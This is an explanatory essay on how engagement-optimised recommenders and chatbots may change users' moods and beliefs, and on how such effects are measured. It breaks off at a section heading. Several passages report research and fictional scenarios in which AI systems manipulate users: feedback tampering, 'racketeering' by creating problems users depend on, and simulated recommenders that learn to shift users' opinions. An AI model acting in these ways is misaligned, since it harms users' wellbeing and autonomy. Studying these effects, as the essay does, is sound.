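# How AI systems can change people's moods and mental health: persuasion, engagement optimisation and the problem of measurement

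## What does it mean for AI to change people's mental states at scale?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems select the posts, videos and products that people see online, and they hold conversations with people who want information, advice or company. Both can change a person's mental state, which is their mood, emotions, symptoms of distress, or beliefs at a given time. Wellbeing is broader. It is how well a person's life is going for them, and researchers usually measure it by asking about mood, life satisfaction or symptoms. Almost anything a person reads changes their mental state a little, but unlike a newspaper or a friend, one AI system, tuned in one direction, can adapt to each user and reach a very large number of them. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, puts the number of daily social media users in the billions, and *International AI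 Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, includes a fictional story of how such a system might go wrong. In "The Cynical Email Helper", a technology company with over a billion users adds a feature that reads a user's email and drafts replies. Many users find the drafts puzzling, so the company adds a private explanation to each one. When Julia invites the user to a party at eight, the draft accepts but asks to come at nine. The explanation reminds the user of an earlier appointment with Kevin and advises against mentioning it, since Julia might be jealous or offended. The company trains the helper only on whether the user sends the draft. Users send more drafts when the explanation has made them nervous, because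 they feel the helper is guiding them through a tricky situation. Training therefore favours more warnings and more secrecy. Over some years, a large part of the population becomes anxious about writing to one another and quick to take offence. The company had measured how much people used the helper but had never asked them how they felt about their email.

A sent draft counts as engagement, meaning recorded use of a product, such as clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. The company used engagement as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for whether the helper helped, which it could not measure directly. Critch and Russell conclude that frequent use is not the same as benefit. They use the term "racketeering" for one way the two can differ. If a system's training reward rises with engagement, the system may learn to create new problems for its users so that they rely on it more, for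 instance by weakening them or by raising what other people expect of them. The story is invented and is not evidence about any real product, but it describes a mechanism that researchers can look for.

### Intended change, by-products and gamed measures

Sometimes a person or organisation intends the change. The intention may be kind, as with an app that delivers therapy, or hostile, as in Critch and Russell's example of a therapy algorithm whose goal someone has altered so that it inflicts psychological trauma. In these cases, the instructions given to the system are themselves evidence of the intention.

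The Email Helper had no such instructions. Its effect on users was a by-product of maximising use, and a company can produce such an effect without knowing it or, worse, while declining to find out. Critch and Russell illustrate wilful ignorance of this kind with a story called "Harmful A/B Testing". In an A/B test a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps whichever version performs better. The fictional X-corp automates this process to gain users, and the software finds that X-corp grows faster when its users cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether users benefit. One of them brings in an outside auditor, who finds no fault because the testing system is too opaque to interpret, and the company carries on. The mechanism is much the same as in the email story, but the blame is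 different, and Critch and Russell class the Email Helper under harms that turn out worse than expected and X-corp under wilful indifference.

A company may also have good intentions and tell its system to improve users' wellbeing, but the system improves only the measure of it. Suppose the email company had asked users each day how they felt and rewarded the helper for cheerful answers. The helper might make email less stressful, or it might equally learn to flatter users just before the question appears. Goodhart's law is the observation that once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies this law to feedback tampering, in which a system influences people into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting them.

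### What the systems optimise

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how this usually works in three steps. A fast, crude filter retrieves a broad set of candidates from everything available. A ranking model then scores each candidate, typically by predicting whether the user will engage with it. Finally, the system adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by breaking up a run of posts from one creator. On social media, the prediction is based largely on how similar users engaged with similar posts, according to *Recommended Selves*. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning such a system to increase recorded use. *Bridging Systems* (2023) says that engagement often works well as a proxy for what people want, but warns that it also rewards creators for misleading,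 sensational, outrageous or addictive material.

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start with a different task, which is predicting text. Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text, over weeks or months, until it can predict and produce text itself. They then shape its behaviour in post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developers reward the model for the kind of answer people prefer. Approval serves as a proxy here, as clicks do in a feed. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model trained this way has an incentive to win approval by any available means, and that a model can also imitate the manipulative behaviour in novels and on the internet.

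### When does influence count as manipulation?

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it. For example, a chatbot that lays out the evidence for a vaccine is persuading the user, whereas inventing a deadline so that the user stops thinking would be manipulation. Most writers accept a similar distinction, though they draw the boundaries differently, and it doesn't settle how to recognise manipulation by a machine. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing proposals by four tests: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

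A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Suppose a recommender picks post *a*<sub>t</sub> for a user in state *s*<sub>t</sub> and earns reward *r*<sub>t</sub>. If training maximises *r*<sub>t</sub> alone, the post's effect on the user's later state does not matter. If training maximises the sum *r*<sub>t</sub> + *r*<sub>t+1</sub> + *r*<sub>t+2</sub> + …, it can favour a post that earns less now but puts the user into a state in which later rewards are easier to earn. Researchers can check for such an incentive by drawing the set-up as a diagram of causes and looking for a path from the system's choices, through the user's state, to the reward. Even where there is a path, the system may fail to act on the incentive because it had too little data or training. A system with no such incentive could still manipulate someone by chance.

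The intent test is meant to separate accidental influence from a pattern of influence. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They add that this does not imply that the system is conscious or excuse its designers. One possible check is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over the person. But researchers have no agreed measure of intent, so a definition of manipulation that requires it is hard to apply, but without that requirement, a random slip would count as manipulation. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers an algorithm much like X-corp's, which tries out variations of an interface and keeps those that raise engagement. Philosophers might say that manipulation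 needs no intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate because it has no intent, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. They might also say the manipulation lies in the designer's failure to take enough care.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because they count influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and as coercion if not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on manipulative tactics in language models, makes the weaker claim that manipulation often operates covertly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples, since they are hard to miss, yet people ordinarily call them manipulative. The Email Helper is also hard to classify by this test, because its users could read every anxious explanation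 but could not see why the helper kept producing explanations of that kind. Asking users what they noticed would not resolve this, because people misjudge how software works and tend to say yes to leading questions.

The last test, harm, may be the hardest to apply. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. For a feed, "without it" could mean random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's feed, or no platform, and each baseline can give a different answer. Manipulation is also not always obviously harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone, but there is still disagreement about whether this is a benign nudge or a slight to their autonomy. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, asks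 instead whose interests the influence primarily serves. A tutoring program that changes what pupils believe about mathematics easily passes that test because it primarily serves the pupils.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of harm. In this framework, manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts a person's reasoning, but it causes outcome harm only if it changes a belief or action in a way that is bad for the person. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, banning subliminal techniques or the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people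 changed their minds. Regulators could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model depending on whether they counted tactics or measured the resulting harm.

### Emotional harm as a safety category

In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these disputes by starting from the emotions. They want safety research and regulation to treat emotional harm as its own category, alongside physical dangers and false information. On their definition, a system is unsafe if it infers, optimises or causally influences people's emotional states and thereby does harm in normal use. The definition doesn't require proof of intent or of hidden influence.

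Ifländer and colleagues describe harms to individuals, groups and relationships. In what they call affective self-alienation, a person's emotional reactions gradually come to reflect what a system has reinforced rather than the person's own history and values. Groups are harmed when, for example, software wrongly detects anger in the faces or words of Black people. Attachment to a chatbot can also displace ties between people, harming friends and partners who never used it. The main argument for treating these harms as a separate category is that they may build up over weeks of individually acceptable messages, whereas safety tests tend to examine one answer and content moderation one post. Ifländer and colleagues also distinguish their subject from research on engagement, which studies how systems affect behaviour, such as the length of a session, rather than how they affect the person.

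The argument about time is persuasive. The definition is harder to work with, because it counts an effect as harmful whether or not the person recognises the harm. Ifländer and colleagues accept that self-reports made at the time therefore cannot establish whether an effect is harmful, so someone else must judge that a user's feelings are no longer fully their own. Their paper proposes concepts and reviews other people's findings, but does not measure the effect itself. Because the definition drops intent and covertness as criteria, it also depends entirely on harm, and therefore on the baseline chosen for judging harm.

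### How large is the change, and what caused it?

Studies of mood and symptoms use different questionnaires, so researchers usually convert their results into standard deviations. One standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores between people. On a wellbeing scale with an SD of 20 points, a shift of 0.06 SD is 1.2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

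A change in wellbeing too small to notice in a friend can still matter across a population. Suppose a product lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), and doctors worry about anyone more than 2 SD below the original average. The share of people below that line would rise from about 2.3 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, or about 340,000 more people among 100 million users. This calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, but that is seldom a safe assumption. The average alone is not enough to tell whether they did, because it would be the same if nine people in ten felt nothing and the tenth fell by 0.6 SD, which would take a median person down to about the 27th percentile.

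The size of a shift in people's mental states doesn't show what caused it. If heavy users of an app are sadder than light users, at least three explanations are possible. The app may make people sad, sad people may turn to the app, or something else, such as a lost job or a lonely year, may make people sad and give them more free time to use it. Researchers can adjust for the differences between users that they have recorded, but can't reliably adjust for those they have missed.

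A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance. Because the assignment doesn't depend on who is lonely, with enough participants the groups start out alike on average, including in ways the researchers did not measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the condition. Detecting small effects requires large studies. An experiment needs roughly 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of 0.06 SD at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

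What a persuasion study measures depends on its comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues had some participants talk with a model that argued for one side of an issue, while a control group read static cards that also favoured one side. The difference between the groups therefore estimates what the conversation added to slanted information, which is narrower than the effect of AI on opinion. Carroll and colleagues note that some manipulative effects may emerge only over long periods, which makes them expensive to study in people, and that companies have little reason to let outsiders experiment on their live systems.

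Even a large, long experiment can miss an effect that spreads between people. In "The Indulging Advice Bot", another story in Critch and Russell, a chatbot helps users talk about stress. In a six-month trial, users report great benefit and almost never regret using it. The makers release a free version, and before long more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing the stress. Friends who receive the same advice take it more seriously than the strangers in the trial did, and whole groups leave their jobs or courses together. Randomly assigning individuals would not have caught this, because it measures what happens when one person uses the bot and most of their friends do not. To detect the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign entire friendship groups, schools or towns.

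## Why would a system built to hold attention change how people feel?

Any effect that a feed ranked by engagement has on mood comes through the kinds of post that get people to act and the time people spend on them, since the ranking doesn't take mood into account. The companies want that time because they sell advertising. Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, explain that a platform's income depends on the price of each advertisement and on how many it can show, and that it can show more when people spend longer in the app. The users' interests may coincide with the company's, but this arrangement doesn't guarantee it.

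### From predictions to a feed

To rank posts, the system first estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that this particular user will comment on it, like it, share it or watch it to the end. It then multiplies each probability by a weight, which people at the company have chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight of a like × probability of a like) + …

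Suppose post A is a quarrel about closing a local road and post B is a photograph of a friend's new dog. The user has a 5 per cent chance of commenting on A and a 4 per cent chance of liking it. For B the chances are 1 per cent and 20 per cent. If a comment counts for 15 and a like for 1, A scores 15 × 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.79 and B scores 15 × 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.35, so A ranks first. If both actions count for 1, B ranks first, with 0.21 to A's 0.09. A ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than four likes.

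The user's tastes are the same in both cases. Only the value the company assigns to a comment has changed, and the formula counts a furious comment the same as a grateful one. Companies revise these weights, as Facebook did in 2018, and each revision reorders a great many feeds at once.

If unpleasant posts provoke more activity, this formula will favour them even if nobody asked for them. Pałka and Ilczuk cite research in which showing people less toxic content reduced their engagement and clicks. They also describe design features that work alongside the ranking. Endless scrolling removes the natural places to stop, notifications bring people back, and pulling down to refresh a feed delivers rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. All this gives companies a motive and a means, but it takes field tests of real feeds to establish whether people's moods suffer.

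### Why use is weak evidence of benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform can misjudge what its users want by inferring it from what they choose, even if its only aim is to benefit them. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. The usual defence of engagement, that people spend time on what they like, relies on the same inference, which economists call revealed preference.

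Their model divides the user into two selves. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other looks ahead, decides whether to open the app at all, and has the preferences that Kleinberg and colleagues treat as the user's real ones. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise the reflective self gets to decide. It remains interested after each item with probability *q*, and while it is interested an item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the session lasts as long as the impulsive self keeps going. On average, then:

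items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the overstay.

If *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, a user viewing content with no moreishness (*p* = 0) views two items and gains 4. If the platform then finds content with a moreishness of 0.75, the session grows to five items but the gain falls to 1. If it had instead found content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, with *q* at 0.8 and *p* still at zero, the session would also have grown to five items, but the gain would have been 10. A company that records only session length cannot tell these two changes apart.

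At a moreishness of 0.8, the session reaches six items and the user's net benefit falls to zero. Above 0.8, the reflective self stops opening the app, so engineers raising moreishness would see use climb steadily to six items and then suddenly drop to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

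Engagement can also mislead when nothing is moreish, because some content takes longer to deliver what the user came for, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have done. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Use can therefore track benefit, but a platform can't tell whether it does from the length of sessions alone.

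This model is theoretical and uses no data from any platform. It assumes that the reflective self correctly foresees how long it will overstay, and so quits when the benefit falls to zero. That assumption is generous to the platforms, because a person who underestimated the overstay would keep opening the app even when it left them worse off. "Benefit" in the model is also not the same as mood, since someone could lose an evening they wanted for something else without feeling sadder.

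### How much of their use do people not want?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure the overstay. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly and independently assigned two treatments. One paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The other gave people a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not immediately override it.

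The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the money stopped, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes less, because using the apps less had weakened the habit. There was no reward for setting limits, yet 78 per cent of those offered them set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use in that group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. They would have little reason to pay for limits if they were using their phones as much as they wanted.

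People in the control group also repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. The error was only 4 per cent, but the two-selves model rules out errors of this kind.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because in their model using more today increases the desire to use more tomorrow. The 22 minutes was measured, but the 48 depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. Both figures come from volunteers studied early in the coronavirus pandemic, whom the surveys had guided through choosing limits. Weighting the sample to look more like the American population raised the modelled estimate.

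Individual effects again vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) calculate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The effects on wellbeing were much smaller than the effects on time. The payment raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain from the payment came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use, so they can't rule out slower effects.

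People can use a product more than they want to and still get value from it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value of individual platforms range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. They suggest distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by whether people would choose to have them if they decided in advance. The experiment can't show whether ranking passes that test, because it never changed anyone's feed. Some of those 48 minutes may be due to an algorithm and some to having a phone within reach.

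### Staying because everyone else stays

A person with perfect self-control might still use a platform they wish did not exist. If all your friends organise their social lives on Instagram, being the only one to leave means missing parties, so the payment you would demand for leaving includes compensation for that loss. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) separated the value people get from a platform from the loss they would suffer by leaving while others stayed. In experiments with real stakes, they asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram while other people stayed, and to value an outcome in which everyone left, themselves included.

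In the 2023 working-paper version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students needed to be paid $59 on average to leave TikTok while others stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. The same students would have paid $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram, although the first pair of sums would usually be taken as evidence that the platforms are worth having. By the working paper's estimate, which counts the harm a platform does to people who are not on it, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform exists. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article about the 2024 version, gives 60 and 46 per cent. In the published paper, the platforms still have a positive value by the standard measure and a negative one once the effect on non-users is included.

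These students asked a high price for leaving partly because being left out is unpleasant. Time limits would not help much, because each student who stays is making a sensible choice given what the others do. The finding concerns students, whose social lives may depend on these two apps more than most people's do, and it is a dollar value, not a measure of mood. The problem also applies to any network that people join because others have joined, however it orders its posts. Still, the two problems can reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out in their brief that one person's unwanted hour online makes the platform more attractive to friends, who then form habits of their own.

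### When a system gains by changing its users

In all of this the user's tastes stay fixed, and the platform only chooses what to show them. Researchers call a system myopic if it maximises only the next response. A recommender that is also rewarded for later responses can gain by changing the user too. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on manipulation, add that no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, but that one optimising over many steps might be able to.

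Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting more accurately, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to influence users in these ways hidden if training gives the system no way to discover the advantage, and they wanted to know how easily a change in training could reveal it.

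Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which a program repeatedly chooses between two moves. One earns half a point more immediately but loses a full point on the next turn. A program trained to maximise only the present turn's reward should always take the half point, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to give up the half point. The reward was the same as before, but selection among the copies had favoured those that happened to choose the move with the higher later score.

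A/B testing can also select recommenders over a long period. A company may train a strictly myopic recommender, try twenty versions for a month each, and keep the one with the highest use at the end. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case.

The researchers simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always made a user more interested in its topic, and satisfied users came back more often. Adding the outer layer of training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and by larger amounts. Because the researchers had built the possibility of such change into the simulation, the result shows only that this sort of training can exploit it. As a remedy, they tried moving each program from one environment to another so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused earlier. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news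 simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward over a sequence of actions. In their causal diagram, recommendations can affect a user's later clicks by changing the user's opinions, which the system does not observe. They call exploiting this path "user tampering". Under their test, a system tampers if it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

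Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender with 30 chances to offer an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. They added one rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

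A myopic recommender would show this user left-wing articles throughout and get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the ceiling, a recommender that started with those would get about 1 click from them and 15 from the next twenty articles, for a total of 16. The trained system learned a similar strategy, and it tampered with every user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, before returning to left-wing ones.

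### A penalty for changing people

If a recommender can perform better by shifting its users' tastes, its designers could estimate the shift beforehand and penalize the system for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this. Designers first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how tastes would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the result with baselines they trust, such as the tastes users had at the start or those they would have developed on a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender.

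The penalised system earns reward for choices that score well by the user's current tastes and also by both of these comparison tastes. It therefore gains less from persuading people to like something that their earlier selves would have disliked. Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users and scored each recommender's choices by all three standards:

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes |
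|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead produced the most engagement, but from users who had come to like things their original selves would have valued at slightly below zero. The penalty reversed this, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. The myopic system also moved people's tastes in the same direction, though less far, so giving up planning would reduce the problem without removing it.

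The version tested in the table had direct access to the simulated users and the rules that governed them. When Carroll and colleagues had to learn those rules from past choices, as a company would, the penalty still worked, but the learned model made the unpenalised planner look safer than it was. The choice of baseline is also difficult, because a random feed is a strange stand-in for a natural life, and a person who discovers a love of chemistry through a good recommendation has moved away from both baselines. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

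All three demonstrations of changed users took place in simulation. Krueger and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the users' susceptibility into the rules, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a planning system would act on its incentive. The simulated users had tastes or opinions but no moods. The argument carries over to moods if a feed can alter a mood and the altered mood leads to more use. A feed that left people lonely, for instance, would get more use if lonely people opened it more often. Simulations can't show whether either condition holds, because both depend on how real people respond.

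Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally focused on short-term engagement, but that training for long-term engagement was a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. These methods can plan, but their adoption by large platforms doesn't show that any of the systems had learned to change its users, which is far harder outside a simulation. Thirty clicks in a simple simulation give a clear signal, whereas a real person's mood over six months depends on many things besides the feed, and a system may never work out which of its recommendations worked. Carroll and colleagues also wrote that, as of 2022, nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

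### Don't companies need satisfied users?

A company might answer that this makes no business sense, because miserable users leave. Any firm that intends to be around in ten years has to keep its users happy, so planning for the long term should fix the problems caused by short-term thinking. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this argument, since people in it do quit when the product becomes bad enough. They recommend that platforms track how many people come back as well as how long each visit lasts. If sessions lengthen while the number of users falls, the content is probably moreish rather than good.

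This protection is limited, as a change to the earlier example shows. With *v* still at 3 and *q* at 0.5, suppose that half the users have an alternative worth 1 per item, as before, while the other half have one worth 1.2. The second group leaves once moreishness passes 0.75. A company that looked only at the sessions of those who remained would go on to 0.8. One that counted total use would stop at 0.75, because losing half its users would reduce use by more than a sixth item from the others would add. Counting total use is better for users, but at 0.75 the second group still gets no net benefit, and the first gets 1 out of a possible 4. A company that wants long-run use has to be no worse than people's next best option, and it can meet that standard without doing them much good.

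The experiments suggest that the real standard may be even lower. People return partly from habit, they underestimate how much they will use, and the students in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues stayed on platforms that many of them wished did not exist. Competition might raise the standard by giving people a better alternative. But Allcott and colleagues note in their brief that people join networks where others already are, which leaves a few platforms with most of the attention and may weaken their incentive to compete by benefiting users.

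To act on this reply, a company would also have to reward its recommender for keeping people over months rather than for the next click, and rewarding later use gives the system a reason to change the user. Satisfied people come back, but so do people who have lost the habit of doing anything else, and a company can't tell the two apart by counting return visits. It would have to ask people how they are. Kleinberg and colleagues note that platforms do run satisfaction surveys, but that these yield orders of magnitude less data than clicks. They therefore propose using the answers mainly to check where engagement can be trusted, which requires the answers to be reliable.

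## Can mental health be measured from surveys, behaviour or text?

Clinicians diagnose depression by talking to the patient. In the interviews that researchers treat as the reference standard, a trained person asks about symptoms, judges how much they disrupt the patient's life and rules out other causes, such as a physical illness. These interviews are impossible to carry out with a million app users, and too expensive on a normal research budget even with a few thousand volunteers, so researchers and companies rely on questionnaires, records of behaviour or what people write.

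### What the questionnaires ask

The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered a person, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm. The eight-item PHQ-8 leaves out the question about self-harm. Other instruments cover anxiety, general wellbeing and passing moods.

| Instrument | What it asks about | Scoring | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
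| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression, past two weeks | 9 items, 0–3 each; total 0–27 | 10 or more |
| GAD-7 | Symptoms of anxiety, past two weeks | 7 items, 0–3 each; total 0–21 | 10 or more |
| WHO-5 | Good spirits, calm, energy, rest and interest, past two weeks | 5 items, 0–5 each; total multiplied by 4 to give 0–100 | 50 or less suggests poor wellbeing |
| PANAS | Ten pleasant and ten unpleasant feelings, over a period the researcher chooses | 1–5 each; two separate totals of 10–50 | None |
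| Phone prompts | Feelings at the moment of asking, often several times a day | Usually a slider or a few short items | None |

Questionnaires can give different results for the same person. Someone who reports no symptoms of depression on the PHQ-9 may still score poorly on the WHO-5, a measure of well-being, because they seldom feel cheerful or rested. Phone prompts about current mood rely less on memory, but people skip them when they are busy or upset, and answering six times a day may change how much attention they pay to their moods.

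The established questionnaires are reliable in that their items tend to correlate with one another and people who answer again within a few days usually score about the same. But changing the wording, format or order of the questions can change the answers, as Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*. People also misremember, so a question about the past two weeks may mostly capture the past two days. For this reason, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) averaged several PHQ-8 scores from the same week in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*.

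Scores also tend to improve when people answer the same questions repeatedly, even without treatment. People who join a study during a bad month often feel better later anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore credit an app with an improvement it did not cause. A randomly assigned control group that answers the same questions on the same days should improve by the same amount for these reasons, so the difference between the groups can still indicate the app's effect.

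The effects can be very small on these scales. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, a 2024 analysis of 100 studies, people without major depression had an average PHQ-9 score of 4, with an SD of 4. For them, a shift of 0.06 SD is about a quarter of a point, as if one person in four had moved one answer by one step. A large experiment can detect a difference that small, but it could also arise if one group came to read a question slightly differently.

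### From a score to a diagnosis

A score of 10 on the PHQ-9 means that someone should have a proper assessment, not that they have depression. The questionnaire counts poor sleep and exhaustion whether they come from depression, a thyroid problem or a new baby. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis in which this cut-off had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85 per cent, meaning that it picked out 85 per cent of people with depression and correctly ruled out 85 per cent of people without it.

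Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have major depression. On a questionnaire, 85 of them score above the cut-off, but so do 135 of the 900 who do not have it. Reporting that 22 per cent of the group is depressed would more than double the true rate of 10 per cent. According to Köse and colleagues, researchers commonly report the share above the cut-off as the rate of depression, which can overstate the true rate two- to threefold.

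Correcting for these errors looks easy on paper:

share above the cut-off = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Köse and colleagues applied this formula to 8,301 American adults from a national health survey, of whom 788, or 9.5 per cent, scored 10 or more. At a specificity of 85 per cent, false alarms would have put 15 per cent above the cut-off even if nobody had been depressed. The questionnaire must therefore produce fewer false alarms in the general population than in the studies that tested it, but nobody knows how many fewer. Köse and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty and assumed in advance that the rate of depression was probably below 10 per cent, but they could still only estimate that it was between 1.3 and 8.2 per cent.

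Moving the cut-off would not solve the problem. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection*, the best-performing cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across individual studies. Much of that spread is probably due to chance, since half the studies had 28 or fewer people with depression, but it shows how much freedom researchers would have if they chose the cut-off after seeing the results.

### Asking people how much they use their phones

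Researchers who study social media and mood also need to measure how much people use it, and most have relied on asking them. Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's reports of their own media use with logs of it. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the two measures correlated at 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The participants' average estimate fell within 5 per cent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. In the other 46, overestimates and underestimates were equally common, so researchers cannot correct the error by scaling every answer up or down.

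If the errors were random, they would mainly hide real effects. A true correlation of 0.20 between logged use and low mood would shrink to about 0.08 (0.20 × 0.38) in a study that relied on people's own estimates. But the errors may not be random, since Parry and colleagues cite work by Sewall and colleagues in which the accuracy of people's estimates was related to their wellbeing. If unhappy people overestimate their use, a survey could find a link between use and unhappiness that isn't there. Logging use with an app, as Allcott and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Logs also contain errors, such as counting time when an app is only open in the background, but these are less likely to depend on the user's mood.

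### Counting emotion words

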